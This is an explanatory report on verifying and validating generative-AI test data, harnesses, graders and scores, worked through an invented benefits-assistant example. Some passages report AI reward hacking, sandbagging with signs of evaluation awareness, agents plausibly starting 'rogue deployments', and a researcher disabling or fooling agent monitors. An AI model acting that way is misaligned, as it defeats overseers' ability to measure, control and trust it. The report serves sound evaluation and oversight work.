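# Independent verification and validation of test data and test procedures for generative AI

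## The parts of a test, and what verifying and validating it means

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other material in response to a request. The best known are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers, buyers and regulators judge these systems partly by tests, in which someone gives the system a set of questions or tasks, scores the responses and publishes the result. In independent verification and validation, a person or organization outside the developer's control examines the test itself, including its questions, answer key and software, so that others know how far they can rely on the result.

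Much of the method comes from older disciplines. Educational and psychological testers have worked out what conclusions a score supports, and software engineers know a good deal about finding faults in the programs that run tests. Chen (2026) argues in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that AI evaluation adopted the software without adopting these methods. Evaluators treat the scoring function of a benchmark (a published test that many people run on many systems) as the definition of success, so they do not test it.

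### From a claim to a score

The example used throughout is invented. A company has built an assistant that answers questions from the public about who qualifies for state benefits, how much they get and how to apply. The assistant consists of a language model, a set of standing instructions and a tool that searches the official guidance. The company asks it 500 questions, judges 460 of the responses correct and reports a score of 92%. A public agency is deciding whether to put the assistant on its website.

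The agency would like 92% to mean that people who ask the assistant about their benefits will get a correct answer about nine times in ten. That is the **claim**, and it is much broader than the fact that 460 responses passed. Its *target population* is the uses, users and conditions it covers, here everyone who would ask a benefits question on the agency's website.

The **construct** is the ability, tendency or risk that the evaluator wants to measure, and it lies between the claim and any particular question. Nobody can observe a construct directly. For the invented assistant, it might be knowledge of the published rules or the ability to advise someone who describes their own situation badly, and these call for different questions. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European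 Union, advises evaluators to define the construct precisely before the run and to state what it leaves out. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that when benchmark documentation leaves the construct implicit, people find it hard even to argue clearly about whether the test is valid.

A **test item** is one question or task, with whatever the grader needs to score the response. An invented example is "I have just lost my job and I have 9,000 in savings. Can I get help with my rent?" Its **reference answer**, the answer that counts as correct, might be "yes, at a reduced rate, if you apply within a month". Some items also have a rubric, a list of what a response must contain to pass. The test data are all the items, with their reference answers, rubrics and supporting files.

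The **harness** is the software that sends the items to the system, collects the responses and computes the scores. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) calls the benchmark the "what" of evaluation and the harness the "how". The harness also fixes the **model settings**. These include the wording around each question, the tools available to the model, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. According to the International Network, different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, so the choice of company to run the model also matters.

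A **grader** then decides whether each response passes. The grader can be a person, a program or another language model, called an LLM judge. In the invented example, an LLM judge compares each response with the reference answer. The *test implementation* consists of the harness, the settings, the grading and the log, which is the full record of inputs, outputs and actions.

The **statistics** cover how to combine results into a score and what to estimate from it. With one attempt per question, the score is 460 divided by 500, or 0.92. Suppose the company had instead asked each question three times, and the assistant got one of them right twice. That question scores 0.67 if the company averages the attempts, 1 if any correct attempt is enough, and 0 if all three must be correct. The rules measure different things, and only the last requires consistency. The company must also choose whether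 to estimate the assistant's performance on these 500 questions or on all the questions of which these are a sample. The agency's claim needs the estimate for all the questions.

The last part is the **report**, which in the example is one line, "92% correct on 500 benefits questions". A reader cannot tell from this line what construct the test was meant to measure, or which settings, grader and model version it used.

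### Verification, validation, testing and evaluation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined all four words in its *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on testing AI. NIST took its wording for verification and validation from ISO 9000, the quality-management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

*Evaluation*, the broadest term, means determining by a documented method whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. *Verification* is evaluation to ensure that what designers and developers produced will "meet the input requirements", meaning the specification. *Validation* is evaluation to ensure that the product meets the requirements for its "specified application or intended use". In NIST's examples, a software provider uses verification to confirm that a system matches the client's specification, and an organisation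 uses validation to check whether a system it is buying meets its business needs. NIST notes that validation, unlike verification, therefore requires knowledge of the use, the context and the user.

*Testing* is one of many methods of evaluation. It uses a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to determine one or more measurable characteristics. The agency could also evaluate the assistant by interviewing claimants who had tried it. These definitions may still change. ISO (2026) modified some definitions when it reissued ISO 9000, and in August 2026 NIST was still asking how to define all four words in its call for comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

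In NIST's examples, the thing being examined is an AI system, but here it is the test. To **verify a test** is to check that it was built and run according to its specification. To **validate a test** is to check that it supports the claim it is used to support, in its intended use. This meaning of validation is close to the one in the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) summarizes the *Standards* as defining validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the ways people interpret and use scores. Validity therefore applies to a particular use of a score. For example, the 500 invented questions may be good evidence that the assistant knows the published rules but poor evidence that the public will get sound advice.

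Both words apply to nearly every part of the test. For the invented assistant the questions would run as follows.

| Part of the test | Verifying it | Validating it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Are these the 500 questions that the specification calls for? | Do people really ask the agency questions like these? |
| Reference answers | Does each one match the source named in the specification? | Would a benefits expert accept it as correct advice today? |
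| Harness and settings | Did the harness send the specified prompt to the specified model version? | Will the public get the same model, instructions and search tool? |
| Grader | Did the LLM judge apply the written rubric? | Does the rubric fail a response that would cost someone a benefit? |
| Statistics | Is 460 the true count? | Does a plain average suit the claim, if some questions are far more common than others? |
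| Report | Do the figures agree with the logs? | Does the wording go further than the evidence? |

A wrong reference answer is hard to classify because it can be a failure of either verification or validation. Suppose that a benefit rate changed in April and the answer key still holds the old one. If the specification said "use the rates in force on the day of the test", the key breaks the specification and verification will catch the error. If it said "copy the rates from the agency's leaflet", and the leaflet is out of date, a faithful copy will pass verification with the wrong answer. Only someone who checks whether the answer is good advice will notice the error. If there is no written specification, a checker has nothing to verify against and should report its absence as a finding.

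### A faithful run of the wrong test, and a faulty run of the right one

Zhao and colleagues treat the validity of a benchmark and the reliability of the software that runs it as separate engineering problems. A test can use a valid benchmark but run it on unreliable software, or the reverse.

Suppose, in the invented example, that the specification called for 500 questions from the agency's published list of frequently asked questions. The evaluator uses exactly those, the harness sends each one as planned, the judge follows the rubric and the arithmetic is right, so verification finds nothing wrong. But every question on the list names its benefit and includes all the relevant facts, while people who write to the agency leave out their savings, mix up two benefits or ask on behalf of a parent. The 92% is then accurate for the list but gives little evidence of how well the system would answer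 the public. Rerunning the test more carefully would only make the result for the list more precise. NIST gives a similar case from security, in which an organisation wants to know whether a whole AI system is secure but examines only the model, and so learns nothing about the surrounding infrastructure.

A well-documented example of the opposite failure comes from Chen's study of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools) deals with a simulated customer by looking up and changing records in a database. The benchmark's scoring function compares the database the agent left with the one a correct solution would have produced. To work out the correct version, the function resets the database and carries out the reference actions in it, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This doesn't affect the score that the benchmark's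 own runner reports, because the function captures the agent's result before the reset. Chen's harness, however, scored each run a second time after the session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the harness compared that solution with itself.

Under the faulty labels, 4,194 of 4,320 runs counted as ending with the right database. When Chen replayed the recorded actions against a clean database, the number fell to 2,883, and the overall success rate dropped from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent came first, though the choice of tasks was not at fault.

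Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, report a simpler bug in their own harness. Two parts of it, written in different programming languages, used different defaults for the same value, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success. Automated tests and inspection of the output both missed the bug, and they found it only through a forensic search of the database.

Faults like these are easy to miss because an evaluation score is usually an average. Zhao and colleagues explain that a fault in the infrastructure may shift the score only slightly, whereas ordinary software would report a failed test. They classified 16,560 issues that developers and users had filed about 57 evaluation harnesses. Errors in scoring were the root cause of only 8.3%, while 41.4% arose at the stage where the harness loads models, datasets and judges. These figures show where people have trouble with harnesses,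 but they don't indicate how many published scores are wrong, because the issues include feature requests and requests for help and leave out bugs that nobody noticed.

Some test maintainers already check for both kinds of failure. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes how this is done for inspect_evals, a public collection of AI tests. Volunteers verify one another's code on part of the data, and reviewers read the logs to confirm that a leading model or a human can complete the items.

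### The other meaning, in ISO/IEC 17029

Auditors will also find the two words used with different meanings in ISO/IEC 17029, a standard for bodies that check claims. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia (ISS) publishes the definitions in English. ISS's *verification* entry defines the word as "confirmation of a claim, through the provision of objective evidence", where the evidence must show that "specified requirements have been fulfilled". The entry's notes restrict it to events that have already occurred and results already obtained. ISS's *validation* entry begins the same way but concerns "the requirements for a specific intended future use or application", and its notes refer to projected information. ISO (2020), in the general vocabulary for this family of standards, describes verification as "confirmation of truthfulness" and validation as "confirmation of plausibility".

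Under ISO/IEC 17029, whether a claim calls for verification or validation depends on the date of the thing claimed. "In March the assistant answered 460 of these 500 questions correctly" calls for verification, and "next year it will answer nine in ten of the public's questions correctly" calls for validation. The ISO/IEC 17029 and ISO 9000 vocabularies often agree in practice, but they differ over a claim such as "in March the test measured the quality of the assistant's advice". That claim concerns the past, so under ISO/IEC 17029 it would call for verification, yet checking it means asking whether the questions suited the purpose, which is validation in the ISO 9000 sense.

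ISO/IEC 17029 also excludes the results of testing and other conformity assessment activities from what bodies can validate or verify under it (ISO, 2019). An auditor who writes that a test score is "verified" should therefore say in which sense. From here on, this report uses both words in the ISO 9000 sense. Verification compares a test with its specification, and validation compares it with its intended use.

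### Why generative systems are harder to test than a classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories. For example, it might mark benefit applications as complete or incomplete. Each application has one right label, so a program can compare that label with the output, and the score is the share of outputs that match. Testing a classifier can still be difficult because the labels may be wrong and the applications may change over time. Generative systems add several more difficulties.

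The answers are open-ended, so there are hundreds of acceptable ways to tell someone they can get help with the rent. Many responses are partly right. For example, a response may give the correct amount but omit the deadline, or be accurate but too cautious to be useful. Someone has to decide in advance which kinds of response pass, and the grader then has to apply that decision to wording nobody foresaw. LLM judges also have biases. Gilda and Gilda cite research in which such judges gave higher scores to longer and more polished answers even when these contained factual errors.

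Outputs also vary from one run to the next. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but the International Network warns that some variation remains, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Suppose that of the 500 invented questions, the assistant always gets 440 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. The expected score is 440 + (40 × 0.5) = 460. The standard deviation is √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2, so most repeat runs would score between 454 and 466. A checker who reran the test and counted 457 would not have found an error, but a count of 430 would be good reason to look for a bug or a changed setting.

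A general-purpose model is hard to validate because validation must refer to a particular use, and the model has no fixed list of uses. NIST observes that developers tend to understand the model but may not know how resellers and end users will use it, while end users tend to know the requirements and context but lack the developer's technical insight. The benefits assistant is easier to validate than most systems because its purpose is narrow enough to write down.

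Scores depend on prompts and tools as well. In the experiments that Gilda and Gilda cite, reordering the answer choices or adjusting the white space could change a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more. An overall score can hide such an effect. When Chen changed the language the simulated customer wrote in, the overall success rate did not detectably change, but the rate at which one agent's runs broke down changed by a factor of two to ten. The invented assistant's 92% is the score of the model together with its instructions and search tool, so the agency could not assume the same figure if it rewrote the instructions or connected the assistant to a different set of documents.

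The system also changes, because developers often replace models, and they or their providers may alter how a model runs without changing its name. Gilda and Gilda propose that every score carry a statement of its scope and an expiry date, after which someone must run the test again. How long a score remains valid is a matter of judgement, but it should expire as soon as the model changes. If the company replaces the model in the benefits assistant the week after the test, the 92% score was measured on a product that the agency can no longer buy.

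## What evaluators and auditors do

The agency in the invented example wants someone outside the company to check the 92% score. One checker might write new questions and test the assistant on those. A second might rerun the company's 500 questions, and a third might read the questions, answer key and logs without running anything. An auditor might ask how the company produced the test. People call all of this "independent evaluation", but the four jobs reveal different faults and require different access.

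Developers do most of the published testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks, and found that 68% were internal. An outsider who only runs new tests therefore leaves most of the existing evidence unchecked.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models, divides outside work by purpose. In *confirmation*, outsiders examine how the developer conducted its own assessment and whether the results support the conclusions. In *robustness* work, they test the same safety claim with their own method. In *supplementation*, they provide the developer with expertise or extra labor. Repeating a test and reviewing its evidence are both confirmation, and running new tests is usually robustness work. The scheme does not cover process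 audits because the Forum leaves broader auditing practices out of its scope.

Outside testing that supplements a company's own evaluation is easy to mistake for an independent check. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes how, at Google DeepMind, outside testers hand over their analyses and raw data, and the company's own experts then rate the severity of the harms and write the reports. The testers' skill may well improve the results, but the company still interprets them.

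### Running new tests

An evaluator who runs new tests supplies the items, reference answers, harness and grader, and needs little from the developer except the system. Suppose that, in the invented example, the evaluator collects 200 real enquiries from the agency's inbox, has benefits advisers write the reference answers, and finds that the assistant gets 156 right, or 78%. The standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 200), or about 2.9 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap from 92%. The company's figure does not hold for the agency's own public.

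If a company reports a score of 92% and an evaluator's own test gives a lower one, the evaluator has not learned why. The company's questions may have been easier, its LLM judge may have been lenient, or the evaluator's answer key may be wrong. A matching score would not have shown that the company's test was sound either, because a lenient judge can raise a score while an out-of-date key lowers it. The evaluator cannot find errors in the company's test items without seeing them.

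OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to decide first which of three kinds of claim they want to support, because each needs a different harness. To claim that a model can do something, they should use the strongest credible setup a capable user would put together. To claim that one system outperforms another, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance. To claim that safeguards hold, they should mount the strongest attack the relevant adversary could manage within a stated budget.

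The test setup can change results substantially. OpenAI cites a test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the top budget, and OpenAI recommends reporting such a score as a lower bound. The agency's claim doesn't quite match any of the three claims, because it concerns ordinary people using the assistant as the company ships it. To test that claim, the evaluator should copy the live product's settings, even if a cleverer setup would score higher.

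OpenAI also lists hazards to look for in every assessment: reward hacking (getting credit through a shortcut), refusals, contamination, broken problems, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Checks for sandbagging can be less conclusive. Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But Apollo found signs that the model was aware of being evaluated in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples, so the correct answers are weaker evidence against sandbagging than they appear.

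### Repeating the developer's test

The Frontier Model Forum calls this job replication testing. Assessors seldom rerun every test, and more often repeat those whose results are surprising, critical to safety, or close to a decision threshold. According to the Forum, they may find errors in the original implementation, biased scoring, or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in the prompt.

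How many errors evaluators and auditors find depends on whether they rerun the developer's code or write their own from the specification. Rerunning Chen's faulty harness would have produced the same inflated success rate every time. A second harness, built from the written procedure, would probably have given a much lower rate, and someone would have investigated the difference. Rebuilding takes longer, and it works only if the developer recorded the exact prompts and rubrics. It makes sense to run the original code first, to see whether it reproduces the reported score, and then to rebuild the parts that compute the score. Evaluators also need a nearly identical version of the model, which the Forum concedes is often hard to arrange.

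Neither kind of rerun tests the answer key. Suppose 15 of the 500 reference answers give last year's rates from an outdated leaflet, and the assistant searches the same leaflet and repeats them. The rerun gives 458 correct, well within normal variation, so the checker confirms the original score. But that score counted the 15 outdated answers as correct, and the true count was 445, or 89%. A rerun also doesn't test whether the questions resemble what the public asks.

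### Reviewing the evidence

A reviewer works from documents and data, without running any model. In what the Forum calls a *methodology review*, the reviewer asks whether the test measures what the developer says it measures, for example whether questions about pathogens test the ability to make a biological weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. In a *holistic review*, the reviewer checks the reasoning from the results to the conclusion for faults such as using data selectively or treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety.

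METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, and had cited an internal survey on how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic's summary of the survey counted one missing response as a negative one. It also considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and their framing. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations, and judged that the report had not adequately supported its conclusion.

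A reviewer depends on what the developer provides. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026 for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data in addition to the August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of that report. In that review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

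As the Forum warns about methodology reviewers, someone who sees only a test's design cannot catch implementation errors or problems that appear only while the test is running. A reviewer with full logs of the invented test could read all 460 responses marked correct and count those that omit a deadline the rubric requires, but would still miss any run that the company left out of the file.

### Auditing the process

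An auditor compares what the developer did with criteria stated beforehand. For a test, the auditor examines who wrote the items, who approved the answer key, who could change either after seeing the results, and what happened to unreported runs.

Suppose the company in the invented example began with 540 questions, of which the assistant answered 460 correctly, or 85%. The company then deleted 40 of the questions the assistant had got wrong, saying their wording was unclear, which raised the score to 460 out of 500, or 92%. A rerun would confirm the 92%, and a reviewer with only the final file could not tell that any questions had been deleted. An auditor with the change history would see the deletions and could ask whether anyone had also checked the questions the assistant got right for unclear wording.

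The same auditor could easily miss the 15 outdated answers. If the procedure requires one staff member to sign off on the answer key, a signature on record shows that the company followed it, whether or not the signer knew the current rates. To catch the error, the auditor would have to bring in a benefits expert to check a sample of the answers.

In *Independent Evaluations* (March 2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that AI auditors ask whether a system's data, including test data, were of adequate provenance, quality, relevance and breadth. It also recommended asking whether the system performed as claimed and suited its actual context. These are still good questions, but the list is now mainly of historical interest because it does not define "adequate" and omits harnesses, graders and unreported runs. NTIA recognised part of the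 problem at the time, noting that calling an independent evaluation an audit would require criteria for both the audit and the auditor.

### What each checker has to see

The four jobs need different material from the developer.

| Material | New tests | Repeating the test | Reviewing the evidence | Auditing the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | None; the evaluator writes new ones | All, in their exact wording | All, or a sample that the reviewer picks | Record of additions, edits and deletions |
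| Reference answers and rubrics | None | All | All, with the source of each answer | Record of who approved and changed them |
| Harness code | None | The version used | The version used | Change history |
| Settings | Those of the live product, if the claim concerns it | All those of the original run | A full written list | Record of who chose them, and when |
| Full logs | The evaluator's own | Those of the original run, to compare item by item | Those of the original run | A sample, traced through to the reported score |
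| Discarded runs | None from the developer | A list, to show whether the reported run was typical | A list, with reasons | All of them, with evidence that the list is complete |
| Model version | The one that the claim concerns | The one originally tested | The identifier in the logs | Record of versions tested and released |
| Staff | Technical help | The people who ran the test, to fill gaps in the instructions | Someone to answer questions | Interviews with those who built and ran the test |

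Discarded runs are the hardest item to obtain because an auditor cannot ask for a run without knowing that it took place. Billing records can help reveal these runs. If the hypothetical company's account shows six times as many requests as one run needs, the auditor should ask what the other requests were for.

Assessors may find it hard to use what staff tell them in interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms from November 2026 that allow outside assessors to see OpenAI's source code and evaluation data and talk to its researchers. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

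Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out what evaluators gain, and what developers risk, as access widens. In their field, a false negative is a dangerous capability that exists but that the evaluator fails to detect, and a false positive is an overestimate of what the model can do. They distinguish three levels of access to the model:

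- With **black-box** access, an evaluator can send requests and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- **Grey-box** access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- **White-box** access opens the model's internals fully and allows the evaluator to train it further.

An evaluator with little access may report a false negative by mistaking a model's refusal for an inability. Access to a version of the model that does not refuse, or to a record of its reasoning, helps evaluators tell the two apart. More time and resources reduce false positives, because evaluators can repeat their tests and learn more about the context. Time is often short. For example, Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

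Wider access takes up the developer's staff time and adds to the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator might work out a model's size from its word probabilities, learn how to get past its safety filters, or carry know-how from one developer to a competitor. They consider leaks unlikely and suggest remedies from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. They draw on existing literature and discussions with experts, which provide little evidence of how much a given level of access would reduce errors. Attackers take an interest in evaluators, though. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) discloses that in March 2026 attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers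 obtained no sensitive information.

Deep access to a model does not give an evaluator access to the developer's test. An evaluator could have the entire model behind the invented assistant and still not know about the 40 deleted questions. Checking test data mostly requires the test items, answer key, logs and change history. A company can share these without revealing how its model works, although it should prevent unpublished questions from leaking.

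Readers usually see much less of the evidence than the evaluator or auditor did. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement for much of the argument.

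### METR's Frontier Risk Report as a hard case

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used those models. METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

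Much of this work was evaluation. METR used four of its own benchmarks and two others, and set eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It also reviewed evidence, including incidents the companies had reported publicly or privately. The work closest to an audit was at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent some weeks testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

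In a frontier AI audit, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it, outsiders use deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. METR had that access, but it set its own questions about risk rather than reporting whether a company met its own claims or a published standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, defends that choice, arguing that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify, so outsiders can do more good by producing evidence.

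The report is best described as a risk assessment that contains evaluations. In OpenAI's glossary, an evaluation is a particular test or measurement, while an assessment is a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, on METR's website, similarly lists risk assessments, evaluation reports and reviews of developers' own assessments separately. METR also prepared private reports on each company, according to its law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), but a private report is an audit only if it measures the company against stated criteria. The label matters because METR's list of evidence includes no check of the companies' own test items, answer keys or harnesses, so no company could properly cite the report as confirmation of its own test scores.

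### How companies respond to findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines whether companies act on what outsiders find. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings that were based on tests or other observations of an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

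For each of the 179, the researchers checked whether the company had publicly responded in a specific and proportionate way, such as by changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and had explicitly linked that response to the finding. In 154 cases (86%), they found no such response. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

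The 86% may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because a company that fixed a fault quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as having made no response. The sample also excludes findings that evaluators delivered only in private. Public documents may not show whether an announced fix worked or whether the evaluator was right. If the evaluator's answer key was wrong, the proper response is to correct the key rather than change the model. Even with these limits, outsiders will usually have little evidence of whether a company acted on a finding.

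The Belfer Center researchers compare this with oversight in industries such as food, drugs and finance, and conclude that formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. A buyer can create some of these mechanisms by contract. For instance, the agency in the invented example could refuse to put the assistant on its website until the company has answered each finding in writing and the checker has retested every fix.

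## Do the test data represent the intended use?

An outside checker who has the company's 500 questions should read them before rerunning anything. Even if the answer key has no errors and none of the questions appeared in the model's training data, the 92% score is useful to the agency only if the questions resemble those the public will ask.

### From the claim to the items

The checker first uses the claim to define the construct, which is the ability the test should measure. In the invented example, the agency wants to know whether people who ask about their benefits will get correct advice, so the construct is the ability to advise someone who describes their own circumstances. The checker then divides that ability into parts and counts the test items that require each part.

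| Part of the construct | Items in the company's test |
|---|---|
| Stating a published rule | 400 |
| Applying two or more rules to one person's circumstances | 100 |
| Noticing that a deciding fact is missing, and asking for it | 0 |
| Correcting someone who has confused two benefits | 0 |

The company has 400 simple questions, 100 complex ones and none for the last two parts. More questions of the same kinds would not fill those gaps. A test has *content validity* when its tasks cover every important aspect of what it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this established term.

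Next, the checker examines the items to identify what else a system needs in order to pass them. GSM8K, for example, is a widely used set of school mathematics word problems. Its creators offered it as a probe of informal reasoning, but a model also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but they would want a further argument before treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

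If several systems have taken the test, their scores provide another check. A test has *convergent validity* if its scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability, and *discriminant validity* if they don't track scores on tests of different abilities too closely. If ten benefits assistants ranked in the same order on the company's test and on a general trivia quiz, the checker would suspect that the company's test measured general knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks.

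Many benchmark designers never explain why their test items measure what the benchmark claims to measure. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. The researchers then used a language model, which they had checked against human labels on 50 papers, to remove off-topic papers, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and they answered a fixed set of questions about each.

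Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks constructed for the purpose. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined set. At least 27.0% relied on convenience sampling (taking whatever data are easy to get), and the paper's other way of counting gives 39.3%. Just 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

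Convenience sampling can unintentionally bias a test. When an exam forbids calculators, its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Scores on a benchmark that reuses such an exam will not predict how well a model calculates with larger numbers, where language models make more errors.

These percentages are approximate. One reviewer coded most of the papers alone, and on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Even so, the low figure for random sampling probably reflects actual practice, because designers who sampled at random would have had good reason to report it.

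### Representative of a stated population

Test data are *representative* if results on them generalise to a stated target population. If a developer calls a test set "representative" without naming the population, no one can check the claim. The same 500 questions might represent the agency's list of frequently asked questions but not the messages that people write themselves.

A population also includes the conditions of use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the API, the connection that programmers use and evaluators usually test, and through the chat website that the public uses. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and agreement between repeated runs on the same item was 2.1 points higher.

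The researchers tried to reproduce the website's behavior through the API by adding the hidden instructions that the websites are thought to use and by varying the settings for randomness and reasoning. Neither change reliably closed the gap. Providers don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers on their websites, so part of the difference may come from a different model. Whatever the cause, the public that a buyer serves gets the website's answers. For the invented assistant, the agency should ask whether the company ran its 500 questions through the product or through the underlying model's API.

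### Frames, strata and oversampling

A *sampling frame* is the list from which an evaluator draws items. The agency could use its inbox, its call-centre records or the searches people make on its website, but each leaves some people out. The inbox omits people who phone because they find writing difficult, and their questions may be the hardest to follow. Even a perfect random sample from the list of frequently asked questions represents only that list, so a checker should ask what the frame was before asking how the evaluator sampled from it.

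*Strata* are groups within the population that the evaluator expects to differ in difficulty or in consequences. In *proportional sampling*, each stratum makes up the same share of the test as it does of real use, so the plain average of the results estimates the score for the whole population.

Proportional sampling works badly for rare cases. Suppose 1% of enquiries to the agency come from people who face eviction within days. A proportional test of 500 questions would contain five of these. If the assistant got four of them right, its true accuracy on such enquiries could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The agency would learn almost nothing about how well the assistant serves the people whom bad advice would hurt most.

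The remedy is to *oversample*, which means deliberately including more of a stratum than its share of real use. The evaluator might write 100 eviction questions and find that the assistant answers 70 correctly. To estimate the overall score, the evaluator then weights each stratum back to its real share:

overall score = (share of real use in stratum 1 × score in stratum 1) + (share in stratum 2 × score in stratum 2) + …

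If the assistant scored 86% on everything else, the overall score would be 0.99 × 86% + 0.01 × 70%, or 85.8%. The eviction cases barely change it. An evaluator who oversamples a severe stratum should report its score separately, because even a correctly weighted average will hide it. Without the weights, the 100 eviction questions would count for far more than 1% of the result.

### Reweighting the 92%

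The company's test had four simple questions for every complex one. The assistant got 384 of the 400 simple questions right (96%) and 76 of the 100 complex ones (76%), which makes 460 out of 500. Now suppose the agency sorts a sample of its recent enquiries and finds that half are simple and half are complex. The score for that mix is

0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 76% = 86%.

The assistant's responses have not changed. The company's figure was six points higher because its test contained too many easy questions. In the previous section's example, an evaluator tried the assistant on real enquiries and measured 78%, fourteen points below the company's 92%. The mix of questions would explain six of those points. The checker would have to find another explanation for the other eight, perhaps the missing facts and confused benefits that the company never tested.

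The new figure is less precise than the old one appeared to be. Half of its weight now comes from only 100 complex questions, and its standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. If the company had split its 500 questions evenly between the two kinds, the standard error would have been about 1.5 points.

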